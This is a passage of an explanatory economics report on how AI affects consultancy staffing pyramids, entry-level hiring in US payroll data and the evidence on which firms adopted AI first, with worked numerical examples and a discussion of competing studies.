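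In a consultancy or law firm, checking is already somebody's job. A manager reads a junior's analysis before the client sees it, much as the tutor checked the study guides. The consultants in the BCG experiment worked alone, so some of their mistakes might never have reached a client. (None of them was a partner, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes a partner would have caught.)

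For firms that sell judgement, the two rival predictions could therefore both hold at different levels. If AI brings weaker juniors up to the standard of better ones on routine analysis, clients and partners have less reason to pay extra for the better ones. People who can spot a wrong recommendation keep their premium for longer, because clients usually can't. But reputation is only a rough guide to who those people are, and a client may keep paying a famous firm for advice that AI could have given equally well.

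### The staffing pyramid

Consultancies and law firms typically employ many juniors under a few partners. The partners win clients and are responsible for the advice, while the juniors collect data, read documents and prepare drafts. The firm charges clients more for the juniors' time than it pays them, and the partners share the difference.

Suppose a partner has ten juniors, each of whom costs the firm $150,000 a year and bills 1,500 hours at $200. Together they bring in $3 million a year and cost $1.5 million. AI then cuts the time needed for each piece of work by a quarter. The table shows how the result for the partner depends on the way the firm charges. It leaves out the cost of the AI and of checking its work.

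| What the firm does | Fees from juniors' work | Cost of juniors | Left for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3.00m | $1.50m | $1.50m |
| Bills by the hour, keeps all ten juniors | $2.25m | $1.50m | $0.75m |
| Bills by the hour, cuts juniors by a quarter | $2.25m | $1.13m | $1.13m |
| Charges fixed fees, cuts juniors by a quarter | $3.00m | $1.13m | $1.88m |
| Charges fixed fees, keeps all ten and sells a third more work | $4.00m | $1.50m | $2.50m |

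A firm that bills by the hour loses money by adopting AI unless it finds more work or raises its rates, even if it cuts staff, while a firm that charges fixed fees gains immediately. Two law firms with equally skilled staff could adopt AI years apart because they bill differently. The gain from fixed fees probably won't last, since rivals with the same AI can charge less. If fees fall by a quarter, the firm that cut its juniors is left with $1.13 million, the same as if it had billed by the hour.

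The last row also assumes that the partner has time to check a third more work. If she doesn't, review limits what the firm can sell, as it does for software teams.

Occupational exposure scores miss most of this, because they don't distinguish a junior who drafts contracts from a partner who wins clients. Wong shows a similar problem between occupations, using an index of how much 746 of them depend on dealing with people, such as by caring, negotiating or persuading. Occupations that rank higher on this index also tend to have higher AI exposure scores, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 depending on the exposure score used. Most of that relationship disappears once he adjusts for how intellectually complex the work is. The exposure scores therefore mainly reflect complexity and are a poor guide to how much of an adviser's value lies in dealing with clients.

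Wong gives IKEA as an example of a company that moved people from answering questions to giving advice. Its chatbot, launched in 2021, was resolving about 47 percent of customer inquiries within two years, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. The new service brought in about €1.3 billion, though much of that was presumably for furniture, some of which customers would have bought anyway. The consultants had been ordinary call-centre staff, so a company can sell advice without employing exceptional workers.

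### Where future partners come from

Juniors also learn to become partners by doing the routine work that AI now does well. Wong cites a model by Garicano and Rayo (2025) in which this kind of apprenticeship is viable only up to a certain threshold. A simple calculation shows why there might be one. If a trainee costs 120 a year, including her teachers' time, and produces work worth 100, the firm loses 60 over three years of training. If she then earns it 30 a year, it recovers the loss in two years. But if AI reduces the value of her work during training to 60, the firm loses 180 and needs six years to recover it. A firm whose staff usually leave within four years of finishing their training would then do better not to train anyone.

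Each firm can avoid this cost by hiring people trained elsewhere, but only while enough other firms keep training them. Senior staff could therefore become scarcer and better paid for some years, even if AI never makes them more productive.

Early evidence on employment is consistent with this. Wong cites 2025 studies by Hampole and colleagues and by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in AI-exposed occupations up to 2024, while hiring of people early in their careers shrank. These findings cover exposed occupations in general, and a fall in junior hiring at consultancies and law firms could also mean that clients are buying less advice. A firm's accounts could help separate the two causes. If clients are buying less, revenue should fall along with junior hiring. If AI is replacing juniors, the number of juniors per partner should fall even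 in years when the firm sells more work.

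## Young workers in US payroll records

If a consultancy hires fewer juniors, the people it turns away may still find similar work at another firm. Payroll records from many firms can show whether young people are doing worse across whole occupations. Since August 2025, much of the debate about AI and entry-level jobs has centred on one study of such records. The records give workers' ages, job titles and salaries, but not how good they are at their jobs.

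### Whose jobs the study counts

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. (Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer support study.) Firms join and leave ADP, which could distort the trends, so the main sample includes only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Large firms and manufacturers make up a larger share of the sample than of the US economy, and the sample has no firms founded after the start of 2021.

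The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores that the language model GPT-4 gave to the tasks in each occupation. The least exposed group includes cleaners, forklift drivers and home health aides. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and chief executives.

ADP has no job title for roughly 30 percent of the sample. Where possible, the researchers fill the gap with a title from another month of the same worker's records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group fell by 12 percent from November 2022 to June 2026 with the gaps filled, and by 8 percent without this step.

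### How the 19 percent arises

Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the group most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4 percent. These figures show no sign of mass displacement, but the youngest workers did much worse. The table applies the study's rounded growth rates to a starting number of 100 workers aged 22 to 25.

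| Occupations | November 2022 | Change | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | −11% | 51 |
| Three least exposed groups | 43 | +10% | 47 |
| All | 100 | −2% | 98 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, it would have reached about 63. It reached 51, and the headline figure is the difference:

**shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19 percent**

The shortfall measures how far employment in the two kinds of occupation has diverged, not how many jobs have disappeared. If five of the 57 young people had gone into less exposed occupations instead, the totals would be 52 and 48, and the same calculation would give a shortfall of 18 percent, even though just as many young people would have jobs. A young person who becomes a health aide because no software firm will hire her lowers the count in more exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed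 ones.

Such moves can't be the whole explanation, because young workers' total employment fell slightly while every older age group's grew. Older workers' employment also grew in exposed occupations, rising by about 10 percent among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups.

On the study's current measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier versions reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures were adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that after they improved their data processing, the firm-adjusted estimates still pointed in the same direction but depended more on the choice of method.

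### Fewer hires

Young workers' employment fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. The gap in hiring rates between the most and least exposed occupations opened after 2022. Since then, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. As at the telephone exchanges, most of the young people affected never had the job. Layoffs may still matter in some places, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

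Base pay hardly changed. Young people hired into exposed occupations started on about the same pay, relative to other new hires, as before. Wages often adjust slowly, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many exposed occupations. Young software developers' pay rose somewhat faster than their older colleagues' for a time. This could be because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, much as average pay among accounting clerks could rise when the lowest-paid clerks left.

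### What kind of work lost its beginners

Employment of the youngest workers fell substantially in software development and customer service, the study's two main examples. Among home health aides, the youngest workers have had the largest gains of any age group, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results monthly. The overall result does not depend on software developers. The decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, remains 19 percentage points when all computer occupations are excluded and falls to 17 when technology firms are excluded.

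The study separates AI use that replaces work from use that supports it, based on Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude. Telling Claude to format a document counts as automation because the person has handed over the task, while asking it to explain a method or check a draft counts as complementary use because the person is still doing the work. The researchers then relate employment growth to both kinds of use and to overall use at the same time.

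Among the youngest workers, only automation was associated with clearly lower employment growth. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, but almost no different for those over 40. More complementary use was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

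This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why the effects of interest rates or the pandemic would follow the same pattern. But the data show how Claude's users behave, and their employers may behave quite differently. The occupations that score lowest on complementary use also hardly appear in Claude's conversations, so comparing other occupations with them reveals little about how people use AI.

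Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes mainly for codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words. For example, a graduate may know the rules of accounting as well as her manager but not know which client's figures to check again.

The study estimates an occupation's reliance on codified knowledge mainly from the education it requires, and its reliance on tacit knowledge mainly from the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Beginners' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. When the study adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation, the second pattern holds but the first is no longer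 statistically significant, which is unsurprising because education is a large part of how the study measures codified knowledge.

Wage data provide some separate support. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses a national survey to compare pay in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with pay in the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with roughly 7.5 percent higher pay in the most exposed occupations. That premium then fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the change in the least exposed occupations. The premium for an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 points for workers with three years of experience and fell by 0.12 points for those with 25 years.

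Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that AI makes early practice more valuable but makes some older expertise obsolete. The late-career losses fit Kogan and colleagues' finding that new technology can hurt people who have mastered the old one. The changes are small enough that they could have been missed in the payroll study's comparison of average pay. They also suggest that the protection experience gives workers does not simply grow with every year.

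### Three reasons for doubt in the study itself

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole divergence, partly because it began before ChatGPT. In a longer sample starting in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, early in the pandemic. It then fell about 30 points by the same measure, which erased this relative gain and left exposed occupations about 17 points below their earlier position.

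They had returned to that position by November 2022. The study argues that a simple recovery from the pandemic would have stopped there, whereas the decline continued for more than three years. This is a fair point, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The figures imply a loss of about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and the release, and about 0.40 points a month afterwards. If AI took over as the cause in late 2022, its monthly effect happened to be almost the same size as that of the earlier cause.

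Education is a larger problem. In the longer sample, the most exposed occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the main sample, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

How much this weakens the case that AI is responsible depends on why education matters. The adjustment removes a false AI effect if the pandemic damaged graduates' education or if demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, but it removes part of the real effect if AI replaces what graduates learned at university. Occupations with few graduates provide limited evidence on this. Among them, young workers' employment also fell where AI exposure was high and grew where it was low, with a visible difference up to about age 30,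 so a problem confined to graduates can't explain the whole pattern.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the payroll sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, shows a gap of 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

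The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than the least exposed. The Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights survey responses may explain part of the disagreement. The national evidence for a gap is therefore much stronger in office-based industries than elsewhere. The 19 percent figure describes established firms that use ADP, so it can't be applied to all young workers in the country.

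### Interest rates and a narrow age band

The best-known criticism comes from Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which sells AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they examined 238 million US job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Exposed occupations are common in finance, information and professional services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

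They also doubt that companies could have replaced beginners so quickly. Almost half of the early decline among young software and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's technology to outside developers only in March of that year, and it didn't launch a business version with stronger privacy guarantees until August.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly conceded this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). After they adjusted for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. The later start also makes the remaining decline easier to attribute to AI, since companies had had more time to adopt it by then.

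They reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes the later 18-point estimate by only 0.1 points. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because no one replaces the 22-year-olds who turn 23. The older groups used for comparison stay the same size. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with a general slowdown in hiring.

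In response, the payroll study reports that the divergence also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where exposed and unexposed occupations hire beginners at more similar ages. It adds that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a single lasting cut in hiring can shrink an age group for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it hires only 80 a year from 2022 onward, the group shrinks by 20 a year for four years, to 320.

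There is some sign that hiring continued to worsen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and by about 4 percent a year after that. A single cut in hiring would have produced a nearly constant rate of decline. The effect of a cut made in 2022 should also have ended by now, so 2022 interest rates will be a much less plausible cause if the gap continues to widen in 2027.

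### The Danish evidence

ADP removes firm names from its data, so the payroll study can't compare employers that use AI with employers that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, can make that comparison for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

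Denmark also had fewer young workers in several of these occupations, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points overall, from about 8 percent. The estimates are uncertain enough that encouragement could have reduced the share by up to a third of a point at the workplaces that gave it. Those workplaces are 43 percent of the total, so chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall decline, or less than a quarter.

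Total hours and pay did not change noticeably either, even for people who used chatbots daily. Workers took on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, but it doesn't rule AI out. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, so the comparison is between workplaces with more AI use and workplaces with less. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If firms did this whether or not they had adopted AI, the comparison would miss it. Any study that compares adopters with other firms has this problem, including studies of American firms observed buying AI.

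The Danish data also end before AI agents were in wide use. The firm-adjusted decline in the US began only in 2024, so the Danish data cover about a year of it. They give good reason to doubt that chatbots caused the losses of 2023, but much less reason to doubt that agents contributed to those of 2025 and 2026.

### Why hire fewer of the people AI helps most?

Customer service is one of the two occupations in which the payroll study shows employment falling among beginners. An employer with an AI assistant might be expected to hire more of them, because new support agents gained a great deal from such a tool.

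Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs explain this by whether AI can work alone. According to Ide's summary of their results in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), AI that can't work alone benefits the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. An assistant gives a beginner some of the expertise she lacks, whereas an autonomous system does her work and leaves the difficult cases to an expert, who can then deal with more of them.

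The substitution threshold shows how both can be true in the same firm. Suppose a beginner produces 60 and costs 50, so the employer keeps 10. With an AI assistant that costs 5, she produces 90 and the employer keeps 35. The levelling effect measures this increase from 10 to 35, and she has gained more from AI than any of her colleagues. But if an autonomous AI produces 80 at a total cost of 30, the employer keeps 50 by using it instead of hiring her, which is more than the 35 it would keep by hiring her with the assistant.

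This explanation fits the losses in occupations where people use AI for automation, but not the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when very few AI systems could do a beginner's job unaided.

A simpler explanation, which works for the whole period, is that firms find it much easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 15 of whom leave each year, and it decides that it needs only 95. It can hire 10 people instead of 15, which cuts its staff by 5 percent and its hiring by a third. When firms cut hiring, experienced people mostly stay in their current jobs, but new graduates don't yet have jobs to stay in.

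Beginners would therefore suffer most from any fall in the demand for labour, even if AI made every worker equally more productive or the cause had nothing to do with AI. This accounts for the age pattern and the lack of extra departures, but not for why demand fell more in some occupations than in others. Automation may explain that difference, at least since 2024. The payroll data can't show how much each contributed.

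AI may meanwhile be helping people who already have jobs move into new occupations. In a study of Danish workers, chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially to IT support and office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Chatbots may have helped them qualify, or people new to a job may have had more reason to use one. The study found no such pattern for teachers or accountants, who need years of formal training with or without a chatbot.

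Ide's own paper is about how automation affects novices' training. In his model, a novice learns tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert and eventually becomes as skilled as that expert. Suppose an expert with a skill of 100 needs four novices, and automation lets her manage with two. An expert with a skill of 60, who previously couldn't afford novices, hires the other two. Everyone still has a job, and total output rises because both experts are producing. But the next generation has an average skill of 80 instead of 100.

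The two displaced novices would accept lower pay to stay with the better teacher, but wages can't fall below zero, and banks won't lend against skills that a novice hasn't yet acquired. Automation reduces the value of a novice's labour, which is all she can offer in return for training. But if automation also frees enough of the best expert's time for her to run twice as many projects, the expert needs four novices again.

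This differs from the apprenticeship problem at consultancies, where a firm may stop training people altogether. In Ide's model, the damage can occur without any fall in junior employment, so it wouldn't show up in payroll totals. Researchers would need to track which firms and managers young people work for. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but no systematic evidence yet.

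### Age is a poor measure of skill

Because age is only a rough guide to skill, the payroll study doesn't prove that AI replaces the weakest workers first.

Suppose a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires six. It might have turned away the four weakest, which would support the idea that skill decides who loses out. Or it might have closed one of its two graduate programmes and lost some of its best applicants along with the worst. The payroll data would look the same in both cases. Starting pay is only weak evidence of which happened, because many firms pay all their graduates the same. If firms had become choosier, they might have paid new recruits more, but young recruits' pay showed no clear relationship with AI exposure.

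The fall in departures also doesn't show whether employers are dismissing their weakest young workers and replacing them with AI. Departures from exposed jobs include resignations, which fall when jobs are scarce, so an increase in dismissals could be hidden by a larger fall in resignations. The records don't show whether the people dismissed were any worse at their jobs than those who stayed.

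## The firms that adopted AI first

Surveys, payment records and job advertisements can show which employers adopted AI, which the payroll records cannot. By these measures, the early adopters were mostly large firms or technical firms that pay well, whereas under the simple theory, firms that do ordinary work in volume should move first. But a firm can adopt AI without replacing anyone, and its size and pay are poor guides to how much it depends on its best people.

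### Why surveys give such different answers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI, and for a few months from November 2025 it added more detailed questions. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the figure to 32 percent. AI use was highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

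Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70 percent of firms used AI, with use especially common among younger and more productive firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by the Federal Reserve's Jeffrey Allen (2026), cites a November 2025 survey of American executives which implies that 78 percent of the workforce worked for an employer that used AI.

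Weighting firms by employment explains part of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. Suppose 99 firms have ten workers each and one has 1,000. If 18 of the small firms and the large one use AI, then 19 percent of firms use it, and they employ 59 percent of the workers. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because of such differences in what they count. The Census figures suggest otherwise, because weighting them by employment raises the rate only to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also found that only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, a much lower rate than the executives gave.

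Measured adoption also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. According to EIG, a US think tank, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent when the new question covered any business function. By Allen's figures, the rate rose from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

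Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI, and they may count very light use. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years.

Finance and professional services produce more per employee than the other large service industries Allen examines. He takes their early adoption as a sign that firms first used AI for analytical work rather than commoditised services. This is weak evidence against the idea that median-reliant firms adopt first, because professional services includes both firms that fill in thousands of simple tax returns and firms that argue cases before the Supreme Court, and the data he uses don't separate them.

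Most of this adoption did not replace workers. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of users used AI only to support existing tasks, and that 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Cuts were more common where firms used AI in more business functions and invested more in it. Once the analysis adjusted for both, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no clear link with cuts. That fits the distinction between assistance and autonomous use, although a firm that already plans to cut jobs may also be more inclined to invest in AI.

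### Firms that paid for AI

Payment records avoid the problem of how people answer surveys. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked payments by 21,559 US firms that use Ramp to employment histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles them from online professional profiles. (Stevens also wrote the study of companies' spending on freelancers.)

The study dates adoption from the first of three months in a row in which a firm spends at least $100 a month on AI. This excludes firms where an employee only tries a tool once, but it also misses free accounts and AI that staff pay for themselves. The study then ranks adopters by their AI spending per employee in those three months, and classes the top third as heavy spenders and the rest as light spenders.

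| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Average number of entry-level staff | 66 | 100 | 10 |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |
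| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |

On average, adopters were larger than other firms, employed more engineers and were already growing faster. About a third had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. Adoption was most common where engineers made up 30 to 50 percent of the staff, and slightly less common where they made up more than half. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that firms with a mixed workforce have enough technical people to set AI up and enough other work to try it on.

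The $100 rule exaggerates the differences in size. A firm with 500 employees qualifies by spending 20 cents per employee, while a firm with five has to spend $20 per employee. Large firms are therefore more likely to count as adopters, and any very small firm that qualifies is likely to count as a heavy spender. Some of the firms in the right-hand column may be there only because they are small.

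The table doesn't show that firms adopted early because they depended on their best people. We would expect top-reliant firms to pay high salaries and employ few beginners, but a firm with expensive staff also saves more by replacing each of them, just as high wages made the power loom worth buying. Software engineers are also well paid even at firms that build routine websites.

### What selection can explain

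Adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so comparing them with firms that never adopted would credit AI with growth that began without it. Kharazian and colleagues instead compare each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, using only the months before those firms adopted. Suppose an early adopter grows from 100 to 121 employees while a later adopter, still without AI, grows from 100 to 110. The early adopter is then 10 percent larger than expected, and the researchers would attribute that difference to adoption.

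On this comparison, heavy spenders' employment was 10.2 percent higher on average over the first 24 months, and their entry-level employment was 12.0 percent higher. Light spenders' employment was 0.6 percent lower, which could be chance. Selection seems to account for the entire 6.5 percent gain that light spenders appear to make when compared with firms that never adopted AI.

Comparing early adopters with later ones removes lasting differences between firms that want AI and firms that don't, but it doesn't account for why a firm adopted when it did. For example, a start-up might raise money in January, subscribe to AI tools in February and hire ten people by December. Comparing it with a similar start-up that raises money a year later would make AI look responsible for the ten jobs, even if the tools had no effect.

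The heavy spenders show signs of this. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, their employment already differed detectably from the later adopters'. The effect is also suspiciously large, growing from about 7 percent after six months to 21 percent after a year and 57 percent after two, although few firms had used AI for that long. For an average heavy spender with 27 staff, 57 percent is about 15 extra people, who would probably cost well over $1 million a year. Such a firm at first spent only about $900 a month on AI. Even if it later spent several times as much, new funding or a successful product seems a more likely reason for most of the hiring.

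The result was stronger among information firms, which include software and media companies. Heavy spenders there gained 13.4 percent, with no detectable difference before adoption. In the other industries, the estimates were smaller or negative, and none was statistically significant.

Selection could also hide replacement. If a firm would have hired twenty people without AI and hired fifteen with it, AI has displaced five workers even though the firm is still growing. The study shows that firms which spent heavily on AI were, on average, adding staff, including beginners, but it can't show how many they would have added without AI.

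Entry-level workers' share of employment rose by 1.1 percentage points at heavy spenders. This is hard to reconcile with these firms replacing entry-level workers on a large scale, but fast-growing firms tend to hire many such workers anyway. At light spenders, the entry-level share fell by 0.5 points and the share in management grades rose by 0.7 points.

### Firms that advertised for people to install it

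In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) find that adopters employed fewer juniors. The May 2026 version covers 281,111 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched nearly 200 million advertisements for AI terms, then had a language model pick out the genuine integrator jobs. They found 10,433 adopters, which make up 3.7 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the employment.

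| | Kharazian and colleagues | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption date | First of three months with at least $100 of AI spending | First advertisement for an integrator |
| Average staff at adopters | 27 (heavy), 193 (light) | 546 |
| Juniors | Lowest two of Revelio's seven job levels | The same |
| Compared with | Later adopters in the same spending group | Firms without such an advertisement |
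| Data end | February 2026 | March 2025 |
| Junior employment | +12.0% (heavy), no clear change (light) | −8 to −9% |

In the main comparison, junior employment at adopters kept pace with that at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9 percent behind within six quarters. Senior employment continued to grow faster at adopters, as it had for years. This comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an AI integrator in 2025. Only about one in twenty of the eventual adopters had done so by the end of 2022, so much of the early fall came before the firms had visibly adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

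A separate analysis tracks each firm from its first advertisement for an AI integrator. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters later and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption mattered, although a firm may have used AI long before it placed the advertisement.

Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, which they describe as about 80 percent of the earlier average of 5.06. But that average appears to cover all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. Their other figures imply that a typical adopter hired around 15 juniors a quarter, so junior hiring at adopters probably fell by closer to 27 percent.

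Even 27 percent may be too high, because the comparison uses changes in the number of hires. If every firm cut junior hiring by a fifth for reasons unrelated to AI, an adopter would go from 15 hires to 12 and a typical non-adopter from about 4.1 to 3.3. The adopter would appear to have cut an extra 2.2 hires because of AI. The estimates for total junior employment compare percentage changes and don't have this problem.

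The study also tests the argument that interest rates caused the decline. Between 2015 and 2021, junior employment responded no more strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy at adopters than at other firms. This evidence only partly addresses the argument, because rates rose much faster in 2022 than at any time in those years.

Junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. If prestige is a rough guide to ability, the fall was largest for juniors of middling ability rather than the least able. Graduates of the least prestigious universities may have been cheap enough to keep hiring, or may have worked in jobs that AI affected less.

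### Why the two studies disagree

The definition of a junior can't explain the disagreement, because both studies use Revelio's job levels. Revelio bases these on job title, work history and age, so "junior" refers to the rank of the job, not how well the person performs. The different comparison firms don't easily explain the disagreement either. In the Ramp data, firms that never adopted AI grew more slowly, so comparing adopters with them should make adopters' junior employment look better, not worse.

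The kind of firm studied probably explains more of the difference between the results. Kharazian and colleagues' heavy spenders were small and growing quickly, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were large and established. The light spenders were closer in size to those adopters and shifted slightly away from entry-level staff. But the number of entry-level workers they employed didn't clearly change, so the studies' findings still differ on how large the effect is.

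The two signs of adoption may also reflect different uses of AI. A subscription can give every employee an assistant without changing anyone's job, while a firm that recruits an integrator probably intends to reorganise some of the work. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, tasks that AI could do became less common in adopters' job advertisements for juniors but not for seniors. Yet the heavy spenders also tended to use more complex AI products, such as coding agents, and they hired more juniors. A growing software company may have enough new work to need both the agents and the juniors.

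### Losing a task in a growing firm

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measure this offsetting effect of growth in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. They use résumés to identify the AI applications that each firm's own specialists developed between 2010 and 2023, then match those applications to the tasks in each occupation. Most of the data predate generative AI, so the effect sizes may no longer apply, but the way the effects combine is still useful.

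Firms mentioned a skill less often in job advertisements when their AI could do more of the related tasks. When an occupation's average AI exposure across its tasks was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 percent, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. This supports Gans's argument about concentrated exposure.

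AI adoption also made firms grow. To deal with selection, Hampole and colleagues use the universities from which each firm traditionally hired. If those universities later produced more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. Firms that adopted more AI for this reason grew faster in revenue, profits and employment. The method isn't perfect, because a university that trains more AI specialists may also be improving its other technical graduates.

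The number of jobs in an occupation depends on both effects:

**jobs in the occupation = firm's total employment × occupation's share of it**

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people, of whom 100 are analysts, and AI reduces the analysts' share from 10 to 9 percent. The firm would have about 104 analysts if it grew by 15 percent and about 95 if it grew by 5 percent. It would need to grow by about 11 percent to still employ 100.

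Some of that growth may come at the expense of rivals. Suppose a rival without AI also starts with 1,000 employees, including 100 analysts, and shrinks by 15 percent as customers leave. It now has 85 analysts, so the two firms together employ about 189, down from 200. AI has displaced analysts, but all the losses are at the firm that didn't adopt it. A study of adopters alone would show a gain in analyst jobs.

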